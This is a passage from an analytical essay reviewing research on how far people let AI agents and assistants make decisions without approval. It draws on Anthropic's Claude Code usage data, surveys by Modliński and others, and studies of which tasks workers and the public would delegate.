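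Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users remain in control. Anthropic acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. Users also don't always interrupt to overrule the agent. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Judging whether supervision by interruption works would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes users caught and how many they missed.

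The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users stay. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to delegate from the start. If so, part of the difference between 20 and 40 per cent comes from comparing different people. Anthropic adds that some users may only be changing the default to the setting they prefer.

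Claude Code also hands decisions back without being interrupted. Of the times it stopped by itself, 35 per cent were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions return some control to the user, but only when the agent identifies something to ask. Like the refund software that refers only the cases it rates as uncertain, it helps to set the limits of its own authority. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

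The study's figures on time are harder to interpret because a faster model can make the same decisions in less time, so a longer turn does not necessarily contain more of them. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less correction.

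### Beyond programming

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through other companies' products. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified 73 per cent of the calls as having some human involvement. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise agents less closely on tasks that leave more decisions to the agent.

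The 73 per cent figure could be too high, because when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude had sometimes found human involvement where there was none. It could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it. Involvement "in some way" need not include approval, since a person who writes the opening request is involved even if she approves nothing afterwards.

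Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). Tool calls are a poor unit for counting decisions, because an agent that edits a program fifty times makes fifty calls, while one that rejects a job applicant might make one.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they can more easily let an agent proceed and correct its work afterwards. Anthropic thinks delegation could develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort.

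But some of the calls came from outside programming. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged the scores within each group. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk.

The trading agents come close to Modliński's example of an algorithm that invests without human consent. If their orders go to a real exchange, the agents commit money before anyone has approved the trade. Anthropic cannot tell whether this happens, because real and simulated orders look the same in its records. The records are therefore evidence that people have built agents to make such decisions, but not of how much money depends on them.

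In a separate analysis of its chat service, Claude.ai, Anthropic found that people in November 2025 more often worked on a task together with Claude than handed it over. Handing over had been more common in the company's previous report, so use has not moved steadily towards delegation.

### Writing the code and approving it

AI companies probably delegate more of their work to AI than most employers do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more of the company's code. Human review would not be the bottleneck if Anthropic had also let Claude approve the code. The 80 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude does, and people could still have formal authority over every line.

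Reviewers' real authority depends on how much they can examine. Suppose a reviewer has time to study 20 changes a day, and her team used to produce 20. With an AI writing most of the code, the team now produces 100. If she has to approve them all, she can study only one in five, and the AI in effect decides the rest, even though the approval rules haven't changed. A firm can avoid this by making unreviewed changes wait, and a review bottleneck at Anthropic suggests that it is doing so at least partly.

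*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure, published by OpenAI, measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. A researcher who had three agents test three versions of an idea all day would use three agent-workdays, but she could still decide herself which version to pursue.

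Anthropic's September 2026 index comes closer to measuring the division of authority, because it rates who leads the work. It found that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Leading a project involves many decisions, so the figure suggests more delegation than a share of code would. But a supervisor who approves each major step has much more control than one who only looks at the finished result, and either arrangement might lie behind the figure. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings. Since Claude sometimes overestimated human involvement in the usage study, the index could understate its role, although a model might as easily overstate it. Independent raters could settle this by judging a sample of the same projects.

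OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people still choose what its research focuses on, which ideas and results to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. This is the company's own account. It covers only the larger decisions and does not show how far researchers rely on an agent's summary when they judge a result. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. When an experiment fails, a researcher who would once have asked a colleague may now get the diagnosis from an agent and have to decide whether to check it before running the experiment again.

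## Who is willing to let a machine decide, and what kind of machine?

Usage records show how often people let a machine act without approval, but not why some people allow this and others refuse. Modliński and his co-authors have looked for reasons in experiments and surveys, mostly by describing a machine to people and asking how willing they would be to let it decide. Their clearest finding is that people who trust a machine and think it useful are also more willing to give it authority. They have weaker evidence on whether willingness depends on the machine's appearance or the user's gender and religion, partly because each study had few participants.

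### Trust, usefulness and consent

The studies start from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis and his colleagues developed in the 1980s to explain why people adopt or avoid new software. The two most important beliefs in the model are perceived usefulness, that the technology would help a person do her work better, and perceived ease of use, that it would take little effort. Both beliefs shape her attitude towards the technology, her attitude shapes her intention to use it, and her intention predicts whether she does. A later model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), adds influences such as colleagues' opinions and the support available at work.

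Intending to use an assistant differs from intending to let it decide. A clerk might welcome software that drafts payments but still insist on approving each one. Modliński noted that researchers had tested whether both models explain people's use of technology, but not whether they explain people's willingness to let it decide on its own. He therefore kept the first model's predictors, added trust, and changed the outcome to the intention to let an assistant make decisions independently.

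*The psychological and ethological antecedents of human consent to techno-empowerment of autonomous office assistants* surveyed 278 people online about the kind of assistant that might schedule meetings or pay invoices. People who trusted the assistant more, had a more positive attitude towards it, or thought it more useful or easier to use were also more willing to let it decide. These are the study's best-supported results. A sample of this size can reliably detect a correlation as weak as about 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But Modliński's summary reports only which hypotheses the data supported, not how strong the relationships were, so a manufacturer cannot tell from it whether trust matters more than ease of use.

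The correlations do not show that trust makes people willing to delegate. The participants gave all their answers in one survey, so someone who likes new technology may have rated the assistant highly on everything. Others may have decided that they would let it pay their bills and then reported a level of trust to match. The two questions also overlap, since trusting an assistant with the bills is nearly the same as agreeing to let it pay them. A better test would change people's trust and measure whether their willingness changes too. For example, researchers could tell one group that the assistant had paid 99 of its last 100 invoices correctly and another group that it had paid 90 correctly.

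Participants also risked no money by saying they would let an imaginary assistant pay their invoices, whereas a programmer who switches on automatic approval has to live with what the agent does to her code. The survey predates today's agents, so most participants had to imagine software that could do this work. Some would probably answer differently now that they can watch software do it.

### Human looks and human names

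In the same survey, Modliński randomly assigned each participant to an assistant in one of four forms: an algorithm without a body, a device like an Amazon Echo speaker, a machine with a screen that displayed facial expressions, or the humanoid robot Sophia. Each form had either a human name or a numeric one. The human name did not detectably increase people's willingness to let the assistant decide.

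Among participants who saw Sophia or the machine with a face on its screen, willingness rose with how human-like they considered the assistant's functions. Modliński found no such linear relationship among those who saw the algorithm or the speaker. He concludes that human-like functions increase willingness only if the machine also looks human. He explains this through mimicry, a concept from ethology (the study of animal behaviour) in which an animal benefits from resembling another species.

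The reported correlations compare people who saw the same machine, so they don't show that people would give Sophia more authority than a speaker. Showing that would require a higher average willingness among the people who saw Sophia than among those who saw the speaker. The participants who found Sophia more human-like may also have been keener on robots to begin with. Modliński's evidence therefore doesn't fully support his advice that manufacturers should make assistants resemble people in both looks and functions.

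A correlation for two forms and none for the other two is also weak evidence that the forms differ. About 70 people saw each form, and in a group of that size a correlation of 0.25 is statistically significant but one of 0.20 is not. For the difference between two correlations to be significant in groups this small, they would have to be about as far apart as 0.10 and 0.42.

Comparisons of average willingness have the same problem, because the 278 people were divided among eight versions of the assistant, with about 35 for each. The table below gives the smallest difference that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.

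| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight versions with another | 35 | 0.67 |
| One form with another | 70 | 0.47 |
| Human names with numeric names | 139 | 0.34 |

If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two of the eight versions would have to differ by a full point for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. The result on names therefore rules out a large effect, but the experiment might easily have missed an increase in willingness of nearly half a point from a human name.

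The participants also had to judge the machines from an online survey. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes a more realistic method, in which white-collar workers in Switzerland met three types of AI agent in a virtual office, ranging from text displays to humanlike colleagues. That research concerned the workers' emotional responses, which do not show whether they would let an agent make decisions, since a worker may like a humanlike colleague and still not want it to approve her expenses.

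### Certificates and countries of origin

A manufacturer can change an assistant's label more cheaply than its body. In the experiment reported in *Applying ethology to design human-oriented technology*, each participant saw one of eight advertisements for a fictitious brand of office assistant. Half of the advertisements mentioned a safety certificate. Each gave the assistant's country of origin as China, Russia or the United States, or named no country. Modliński and Gladden, again reasoning from animal behaviour, expected a certificate to signal safety and a country to signal belonging, and thought women would pay more attention to both.

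Women were more willing to let the assistant decide when it had a certificate and no stated origin. Neither label made a significant difference among men. The journal abstract reports 295 participants, while Modliński later reported 274. Both put the share of women at 54 per cent.

The experiment had 274 participants, so about 63 men saw an assistant with a certificate and about 63 saw one without. Groups of this size can reliably reveal only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so men may respond to certificates too, but less strongly than that. The finding about women who saw a certificate and no country rests on even fewer people, since only about 18 women saw each advertisement. The experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups of 18 only if it exceeded 0.9 standard deviations.

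It is also unclear whether the labels affected consent to the machine's decisions or only interest in the product. In the abstract, the overall result is a higher intention to *use* the assistant, but the result for women is a higher intention to *allow it to make independent decisions*. A certificate might reassure someone enough to install an assistant but not enough to let it pay invoices unchecked.

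People preferred an assistant whose origin they did not know, perhaps because each of the three named countries put some of them off. If country of origin works as a signal of belonging, a local product should do better than an anonymous one. The experiment cannot show whether it would, because none of the advertisements offered an assistant from Poland or another country in the European Union.

Modliński recommends that the industry develop safety certificates, because he found only one on the market and manufacturers did not use it widely. His experiment supports this as marketing advice, but it provides less evidence that certificates protect users, because the certificate in the advertisements was for a product that did not exist. People who delegate more readily because of a certificate are better off only if certified assistants make better decisions.

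### Gender, religion and beliefs about humans

Modliński and two colleagues surveyed 227 people about self-driving cars. More than forty earlier studies had examined who accepts autonomous technologies, most of them also about self-driving cars. Some found differences between men and women, and others did not. The new survey also considered how religious the participants were as Catholics, which the earlier studies had not.

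Highly religious Catholics trusted self-driving cars less and viewed them more negatively than less religious Catholics did. Highly religious men in particular were more negative and less trusting than both nonreligious men and highly religious women. Modliński suggests that if the gap between men and women depends on religiosity, studies of populations with different beliefs could produce different results about gender.

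He attributes the pattern to status. In another of his studies, consumers objected more when machines took over work that people associate with human creativity and experience. He infers that the more status an activity gives people, the more strongly they resist handing it over, and that this may apply to driving. But none of the survey's hypotheses concerned the status people get from driving, so this explanation still needs to be tested. The sample may also be unusual, because many potential participants withdrew after learning what the questions were about.

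The survey is less directly about techno-empowerment than the two experiments on office assistants, because it measured attitudes and trust rather than willingness to hand over decisions. Modliński treats self-driving cars as a separate case, since their users can't choose between granting autonomy and checking each proposal. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars because she enjoys driving may still be happy to let software choose her route.

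Other research gives less weight to religion and gender. *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, based on a global survey about robots in service industries, found that religiosity was related to people's attitudes towards robots, but not particularly strongly, and that other attitudes mattered more. Age, gender, wealth and education were not notably related to how people saw the robots. There is also no obvious reason to expect religious people to be resistant everywhere. *Religion and Emotions towards Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the view that technology displaces religion and humanistic values with the view that faith and innovation need not conflict.

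A gender difference in acceptance may also come from differences in experience or attitudes between the men and women in a sample. *Acceptance of self-driving cars among the university community* (Hőgye-Nagy, Kovács and Kurucz, 2023) examined gender together with people's previous experience, their readiness to adopt technology and their attitudes to the cars. Because experience and attitudes can change, it is risky to treat a gender difference in one sample as a fixed trait.

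Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *What Influences Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a recent survey in Poland in which fear of technology did not necessarily lead people to reject autonomous vehicles. In a separate study, Wiesław Talik of the Catholic University of Lublin found that neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, was among the predictors of people's general attitude to AI. Together, these results suggest that how AI makes people feel may not reliably predict what they will allow it to do.

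In three later experiments with 525 Polish and American participants, Modliński and the marketing researcher Rebecca Trump studied the belief that humans are superior to other species. According to the news service Science in Poland, people who held this belief found it easier to trust chatbots, especially when the researchers presented automation as an improvement to routine processes. People less inclined to this belief were more likely to fear automation as a threat to human autonomy.

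People who rank humans highest may trust chatbots most because they see them as mere tools, which could not threaten their position. If so, making a chatbot more human-like could put off the people who trust it most. However, the experiments were about trust in customer service, and a customer can trust a chatbot to find her order without wanting it to settle her complaint.

### Employees who already work with bots

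Modlinski and colleagues questioned 126 employees of four international companies in Poland that routinely used robotic process automation (RPA), so the employees could draw on daily experience with automation when they answered. The researchers simulated the imminent introduction of a successor to RPA with added AI, which would make decisions itself, and asked whether employees would be willing to give it that power.

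The employees' views of the current software influenced their willingness to empower its successor, but the strength of this influence depended on their gender and on how they perceived their workplace. Statisticians call such a pattern *moderation*. A regression captures it with an interaction term, which multiplies two of the predictors together:

willingness = *a* + *b* × view + *c* × workplace + *d* × (view × workplace) + error

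Here, "view" is an employee's opinion of the current software and "workplace" is her opinion of her workplace, both in standard deviations above or below the average. When her opinion of the software improves by one standard deviation, her predicted willingness changes by *b* + *d* × workplace. If *b* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, the change is 0.6 for an employee whose opinion of her workplace is one standard deviation above average and 0.2 for one whose opinion is one standard deviation below. If *d* were zero, the change would be 0.4 for everyone and there would be no moderation.

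To examine gender, researchers replace "workplace" with a variable that is 0 for men and 1 for women. The coefficient *d* measures how much more, or less, a good opinion of the current software affects women's willingness than men's. It does not measure whether women are more willing overall. A company could find that men and women are equally willing on average, but that only the women's willingness depends on their opinion of the current software.

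Moderation is hard to detect in a small sample. If half of the 126 employees were women, the study could reliably detect a gender difference only if *d* were at least about 0.5, such as a coefficient of 0.1 for men and 0.6 for women. Small studies that find a significant interaction also tend to overestimate it, because only the larger estimates reach significance. In a follow-up, Modlinski and colleagues found that the results were new to managers at the four companies and that the managers could act on them. This is evidence that managers care about the subject, but only repeating the study with other employees could confirm the pattern.

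Pomrehn and Göttel come closest to such a repeat. They surveyed 224 employees about AI at work, using an extended version of UTAUT, and found that age, gender, experience and attitude towards AI moderated only some of the model's relationships. Their results support the idea that the same belief affects some people's acceptance more than others', but they do not confirm the finding from Poland, because they concern the acceptance of AI in general rather than the transfer of decisions to it. Searching for moderators also produces false positives. If a study tests four moderators on seven predictors, one or two of the 28 tests will probably be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level.

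The finding about workplace perceptions fits with other research on employees. *Employee AI Adoption and Usage* (2025), which examines demographic differences and anxiety at work, argues that models of technology acceptance should include emotions and organizational factors. This makes particular sense for delegation, because an employee's willingness to let a bot decide may depend less on her opinion of the bot than on what she expects her employer to do once it can decide without her.

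Some employees may object to the change itself. *Old Ways or New Bots* (2025) uses an online experiment and a case study to examine status quo bias in the adoption of RPA. People with this bias prefer the present arrangement because it is already in place. This complicates any survey that asks employees about a successor to their current software. An employee who likes her current bot may welcome a more powerful version, or she may want to keep the one she knows. If she wants to keep it, we could infer little from her refusal about whether she thinks machines should make decisions.

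### How much authority would people grant?

Neither of Modliński's experiments on office assistants varied how much the machine could decide. A participant who declined to let an assistant act independently might have accepted one that gave her a day to veto its decisions. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied professional software developers at Microsoft who already use AI tools at work, and measured in finer detail how much they would let a machine decide.

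The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Choudhuri and colleagues then graded 1,535 answers from 448 developers on a five-level scale, by the most autonomy each answer allowed. At level 3, the AI does the work, but a developer must approve it before it takes effect. At level 4, the AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto the result. At level 5, the AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement. Levels 4 and 5 therefore correspond to techno-empowerment in the narrow sense.

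The median answer was level 3, which requires human approval. In 26 per cent of answers, the developer would let the AI proceed without requiring approval. These comprised 10 per cent that kept an optional human veto and 16 per cent that kept practically no human control. Answers varied considerably with the task, but some developers were also more willing than others to let AI decide on the same kind of work.

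Developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy, as did those with a higher tolerance for risk. Choudhuri and colleagues found that one standard deviation more AI experience multiplied the odds of a developer accepting level 4 or 5 by 1.29, and one standard deviation more risk tolerance multiplied them by 1.41. For a developer who started with a 26 per cent chance of accepting such autonomy, the added experience would raise it to about 31 per cent, and the added risk tolerance to about 33 per cent. These differences are modest, and the link with experience may partly run the other way, since people who are happy to delegate will use AI tools more.

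Neither years of software engineering experience nor technophilia, an enthusiasm for new technology, made a significant difference. This seems to conflict with Modliński's finding that people with a positive attitude are more willing to delegate, but he asked about attitudes to a particular assistant rather than to technology in general. A developer can like new technology and still want to approve every change to her code. The estimated effect of technophilia was close to zero (0.02) but imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.25, so the data cannot exclude an effect almost as large as the 0.26 estimated for AI experience on the same scale.

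Choudhuri and colleagues deliberately left out trust, which Modliński had added to the acceptance model. In their view, trust concerns whether AI *can* do a task, whereas autonomy concerns whether it *should*. If people withhold authority only because they doubt the machine's ability, they will gradually hand over more as AI improves. If they also have other reasons, some will continue to refuse a machine they know is reliable. One developer, for example, enjoyed coding and so did not want AI to write all the code from a design.

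The grades depend on how fully people described what they wanted. One developer hoped AI would build more automated tests, so that even a product manager could say what needed testing and leave the rest to the AI. The researchers placed this at level 5, although the comment does not say whether anyone would check the tests before use. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote. Two researchers regraded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models. This suggests that the graders applied the rules consistently, but it does not show that the developers meant what the rules assumed. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a level from a brief answer is imperfect.

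The sample is also selective. The researchers invited 8,000 developers, of whom 1,193 responded, and dropped 412 because they gave no substantial answers to the open questions. The 448 in the final sample probably had more to say about AI than their colleagues. They also work for a company that promotes it. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that this makes the developers' reluctance more convincing, since people elsewhere would probably be more reluctant. By the same reasoning, the 26 per cent figure may be too high for other workplaces.

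The developers' traits, their feelings about each task and the type of work together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they would give AI, which may be the study's most useful result for predicting who will delegate. The figure rose to 49 per cent when the statistical model also allowed each developer a general tendency to grant more or less autonomy. Developers thus differed quite consistently in how much they would let AI decide, but mostly for reasons that questions about experience, risk and enthusiasm did not capture.

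## Which decisions do people want to keep?

A person who lets software book her flights may still refuse to let it change her medication. Three groups of researchers have studied where people draw such lines by asking about many decisions at once. One asked a few dozen people open questions, one surveyed 1,500 American workers, and one surveyed 289 American adults about nine areas of life. In all three studies, people were reluctant to give up activities that call for empathy or that they find rewarding. It is harder to tell whether they would keep these activities if machines became better at them, because many of the questions do not separate doubts about a machine's ability from the view that a person should decide.

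### Grounds for refusal

Modliński, Kedziora and Kedziora report two qualitative studies in a chapter of the volume edited by Paliszkiewicz and colleagues. In the first, they asked 42 people which decisions they would never let a machine make on its own, and why. Participants had a week to write their answers and then explained them in interviews. The decisions they wanted to keep ranged from waging war and jailing people to hiring, diagnosing illness, driving and cleaning.

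The researchers found eight grounds for these refusals. People wanted humans to make decisions that they thought were complex or required empathy, human experience or intuition. They also objected to machines making decisions that could harm human life, have long-term effects, affect their personal space or lead to a loss of control. One participant pointed out that courts give different sentences for the same crime because judges consider the circumstances. He thought a machine could not do this, since it could not put itself in another person's position.

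In the second study, workers said they would not hand over tasks that they saw as time-consuming, difficult or risky, that carried responsibility, that involved social interaction, or that gave them pleasure.

People's wish to keep time-consuming tasks is surprising, because saving time is a common reason to automate. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers why they would want an AI agent to take over a task, and 69 per cent of the favourable answers included freeing up time for more valuable work. Workers may keep time-consuming tasks to protect their jobs, since a report that takes up half of a worker's week also justifies half of her job. Shao and colleagues found that workers were somewhat less willing to automate a task when they feared losing their job over it (a correlation of −0.22).

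Only 31 of the 42 people in the first study returned the questionnaire. Eight of the others, all over 40, declined because they believed no machine should make any decision without human approval. Since these eight would in effect keep every decision, leaving them out makes refusal seem to depend more on the type of decision than it did among everyone the researchers approached. Only six of the 31 respondents were over 40, so more people in that age group declined the questionnaire on principle than completed it.

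The researchers stopped finding substantially new reasons after 15 questionnaires, which suggests that they had covered the views of people willing to take part. Two thirds of these people were under 30, and more answers from similar people could not have replaced those of the eight who declined. With 31 respondents, the study shows the variety of people's reasons better than how common each one is.

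### An equal partnership

Shao and colleagues measured preferences on a larger scale. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about computer tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in all. A group of 52 AI researchers and practitioners also rated the same tasks by what AI agents could do at the time.

Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much a task needs a person. A higher number means more human involvement, the opposite of the ten-level scale of automation. The example in the table, a monthly sales report, is invented.

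| Level | Human involvement | Writing a sales report |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent does the whole task | The agent compiles and sends the report |
| H2 | A little, for the best result | The worker corrects an occasional figure |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone | The agent analyses the sales and the worker interprets them |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | The agent cannot finish until the worker explains unusual results |
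| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous involvement | The worker takes part in every step |

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5. The experts rated 16 occupations as mainly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent and a lower level for about 26 per cent. The gap for any single task is less reliable, because the experts agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

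Shao and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that workers want more agency than is technically necessary. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", rather than how much they wanted. A proofreader who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved, or she may expect the agent to miss mistakes. If she expects mistakes, she and the experts disagree about what AI can do, and she might choose a lower level of collaboration after using a better agent.

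A separate question is better evidence of what workers want, because it asked them to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely. On average, they favoured automation for 46 per cent of tasks, but only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more out of 5, and only 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. These averages can hide disagreement, since a task scores 3 whether everyone is lukewarm or half the workers want to give it up entirely and half want to keep it. Workers tended to be less willing to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28). Those in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17 per cent of tasks, and some who welcomed help organising their work did not want AI to create anything.

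### From booking travel to emotional support

*Future of Work with AI Agents* covers only paid work. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday life as well. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine domains, and showed each participant one randomly chosen scenario from each domain. Participants imagined that an AI system could do the whole task, and chose how much of the task they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

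| Domain | Average preference for automation |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Mental health stands out. Participants wanted AI to do none of the task in 32 per cent of their answers about it, compared with 16 per cent across all domains. The averages for the other domains are closer together, and the order of work, physical health and creative work could easily change in another sample. The ranking also depends on which five tasks represent each domain.

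The low position of mental health agrees with the other two studies. One participant in the study by Modliński, Kedziora and Kedziora would never let a machine care for a pet, a child or an elderly person, because it might meet their basic needs without returning their feelings. Workers in Shao and colleagues' survey associated tasks at H5 with communication between people. Wheeler and colleagues also found that participants wanted less automation if they worried it would make their lives less fulfilling, which is consistent with workers wanting to protect their enjoyment of work.

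The evidence about stakes is less consistent. Physical health ranks low, as expected if people keep decisions that could harm them, but personal finance is about average, even though a bad investment can cost someone her savings. Modliński's participants also refused to hand over driving and cleaning, while travel and household management rank fairly high in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks, since booking a trip is safer than driving, and adjusting the heating is less intrusive than having a robot clean the bedroom.

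Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor predicted the amount of automation people wanted when the other factors stayed the same. They adjusted for the domain, the scenario and participants' characteristics. Each coefficient below is the predicted change on the scale from 0 to 4 when a factor rises by one point on its own five-point scale. For previous use of AI for the task, the coefficient is the predicted difference between participants who had used it and those who had not.

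| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | 0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting AI to lead in a team | 0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Previous use of AI for the task | 0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expected financial savings | 0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Collaboration the task needs | 0.012 | −0.028 to 0.051 |
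| Privacy concern | 0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

If one participant rates her trust in the agent at 4 and another at 2, the model predicts a 0.95-point difference in how much they want AI to do, which is larger than the gap between travel and mental health. Going from no worry about fulfilment to extreme worry lowers the prediction by only 0.31 points. However, as in Modliński's survey of office assistants, some of the link with trust may come from overlap between the questions.

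Once the regression accounted for trust and the other factors, neither a task's effect on the participant's own long-term well-being or identity (0.012) nor its effect on people she cared about (−0.019) predicted her answer. Stakes could still matter by changing how much people trust AI. If people trust AI less with a serious task and therefore want to automate less of it, comparing participants with the same level of trust would hide the effect of the stakes. Privacy, which worried people most in mental health and personal finance, also added little to the regression but could influence people through trust in the same way.

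### Doing the work and having the last word

Wheeler and colleagues distinguish four aspects of delegation, arguing that a single question about automation is too coarse. *Execution* is how much of the work the AI does, and *collaboration* is how far the person stays involved. *Leadership* is how far the AI directs the activity. *Authority* is whether important actions remain subject to the person's approval, review or override.

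A traveller who wants AI to do "the entire amount" of the work of arranging a holiday might have any of these arrangements in mind:

| What the AI does | Execution | Collaboration | Leadership | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books exactly the trip she has chosen | AI | Little | Traveller | Traveller |
| Plans the trip with her and books it once she agrees | AI | Much | AI | Traveller |
| Chooses a trip and books it without asking | AI | Little | AI | AI |

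Only the last arrangement is techno-empowerment in the narrow sense, and her answer about execution does not show whether she would accept it. Neither would a question about collaboration, because she might discuss plans at length with an agent that then makes the booking without her consent. The Human Agency Scale has the same gap, since two workers who both want an equal partnership may disagree about who should have the final say.

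The survey results support treating collaboration and execution as separate. The coefficient for collaboration is almost zero, but it should be clearly negative if wanting to stay involved were the opposite of wanting automation. Wanting AI to lead predicts wanting more automation, though the two are far from identical. A company that designed an agent using only the answers about execution could give it too much authority.

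Wheeler and colleagues drew their findings on authority from an open question about how participants would want the AI to perform the task, not from ratings. In 66 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers, participants described AI that helped or worked alongside them, and in 48 per cent they described AI that carried out the task itself. Both descriptions appeared in 26 per cent. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any.

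The researchers call this pattern "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but the person keeps authority over the important decisions. The pattern is plausible, but only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for the person. Nobody had asked the participants who should approve the result, so some of the others may have taken their own approval for granted, while some may have been happy to do without it. Choudhuri and colleagues graded the Microsoft developers' answers specifically on whether they required approval, and the median answer did.

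These figures also leave out some of the strongest objectors. Everyone in the survey had used AI before, and about 62 per cent had a positive attitude towards it. Participants who wanted AI to do none of a task did not see the open question about that task. The answers are therefore better evidence of the conditions under which people would delegate than of why others refuse. The same is true of the questionnaire that eight people over 40 declined to fill in.

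### Would a better machine change people's minds?

Several of the reasons for keeping decisions in Modliński, Kedziora and Kedziora's first study are beliefs about what machines can do. One participant thought that robots could not read an elderly person's gestures, and another thought that they would keep using the same technique instead of finding a new one. A machine that was good at reading gestures and finding new techniques would remove these two objections, but it would not remove an objection to losing control, because a more capable machine could leave the person with even less to decide.

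The objection that machines lack empathy can be of either kind. The participant who wanted human judges may have expected a machine to give worse sentences because it cannot understand a defendant. Or he may have thought that only someone who can understand defendants has the right to send them to prison. Researchers could distinguish these views by asking whether he would accept a machine whose sentences were as fair as those of the best judges.

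In Shao and colleagues' interviews, doubts about AI's ability were more common. About 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, 23 per cent feared it would replace them, and 16 per cent mentioned its lack of human qualities. The last group's concerns included losing creative control and their own say in decisions.

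Simon Friis and James Riley tested the distinction more directly in a survey of 2,357 American adults, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI's current abilities and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported automating 30 per cent of occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits.

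An abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) describes 12 per cent of occupations as off-limits however well AI performs, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, while file clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges were also near the top, at 5.62, which fits the view that judging people differs from processing their files.

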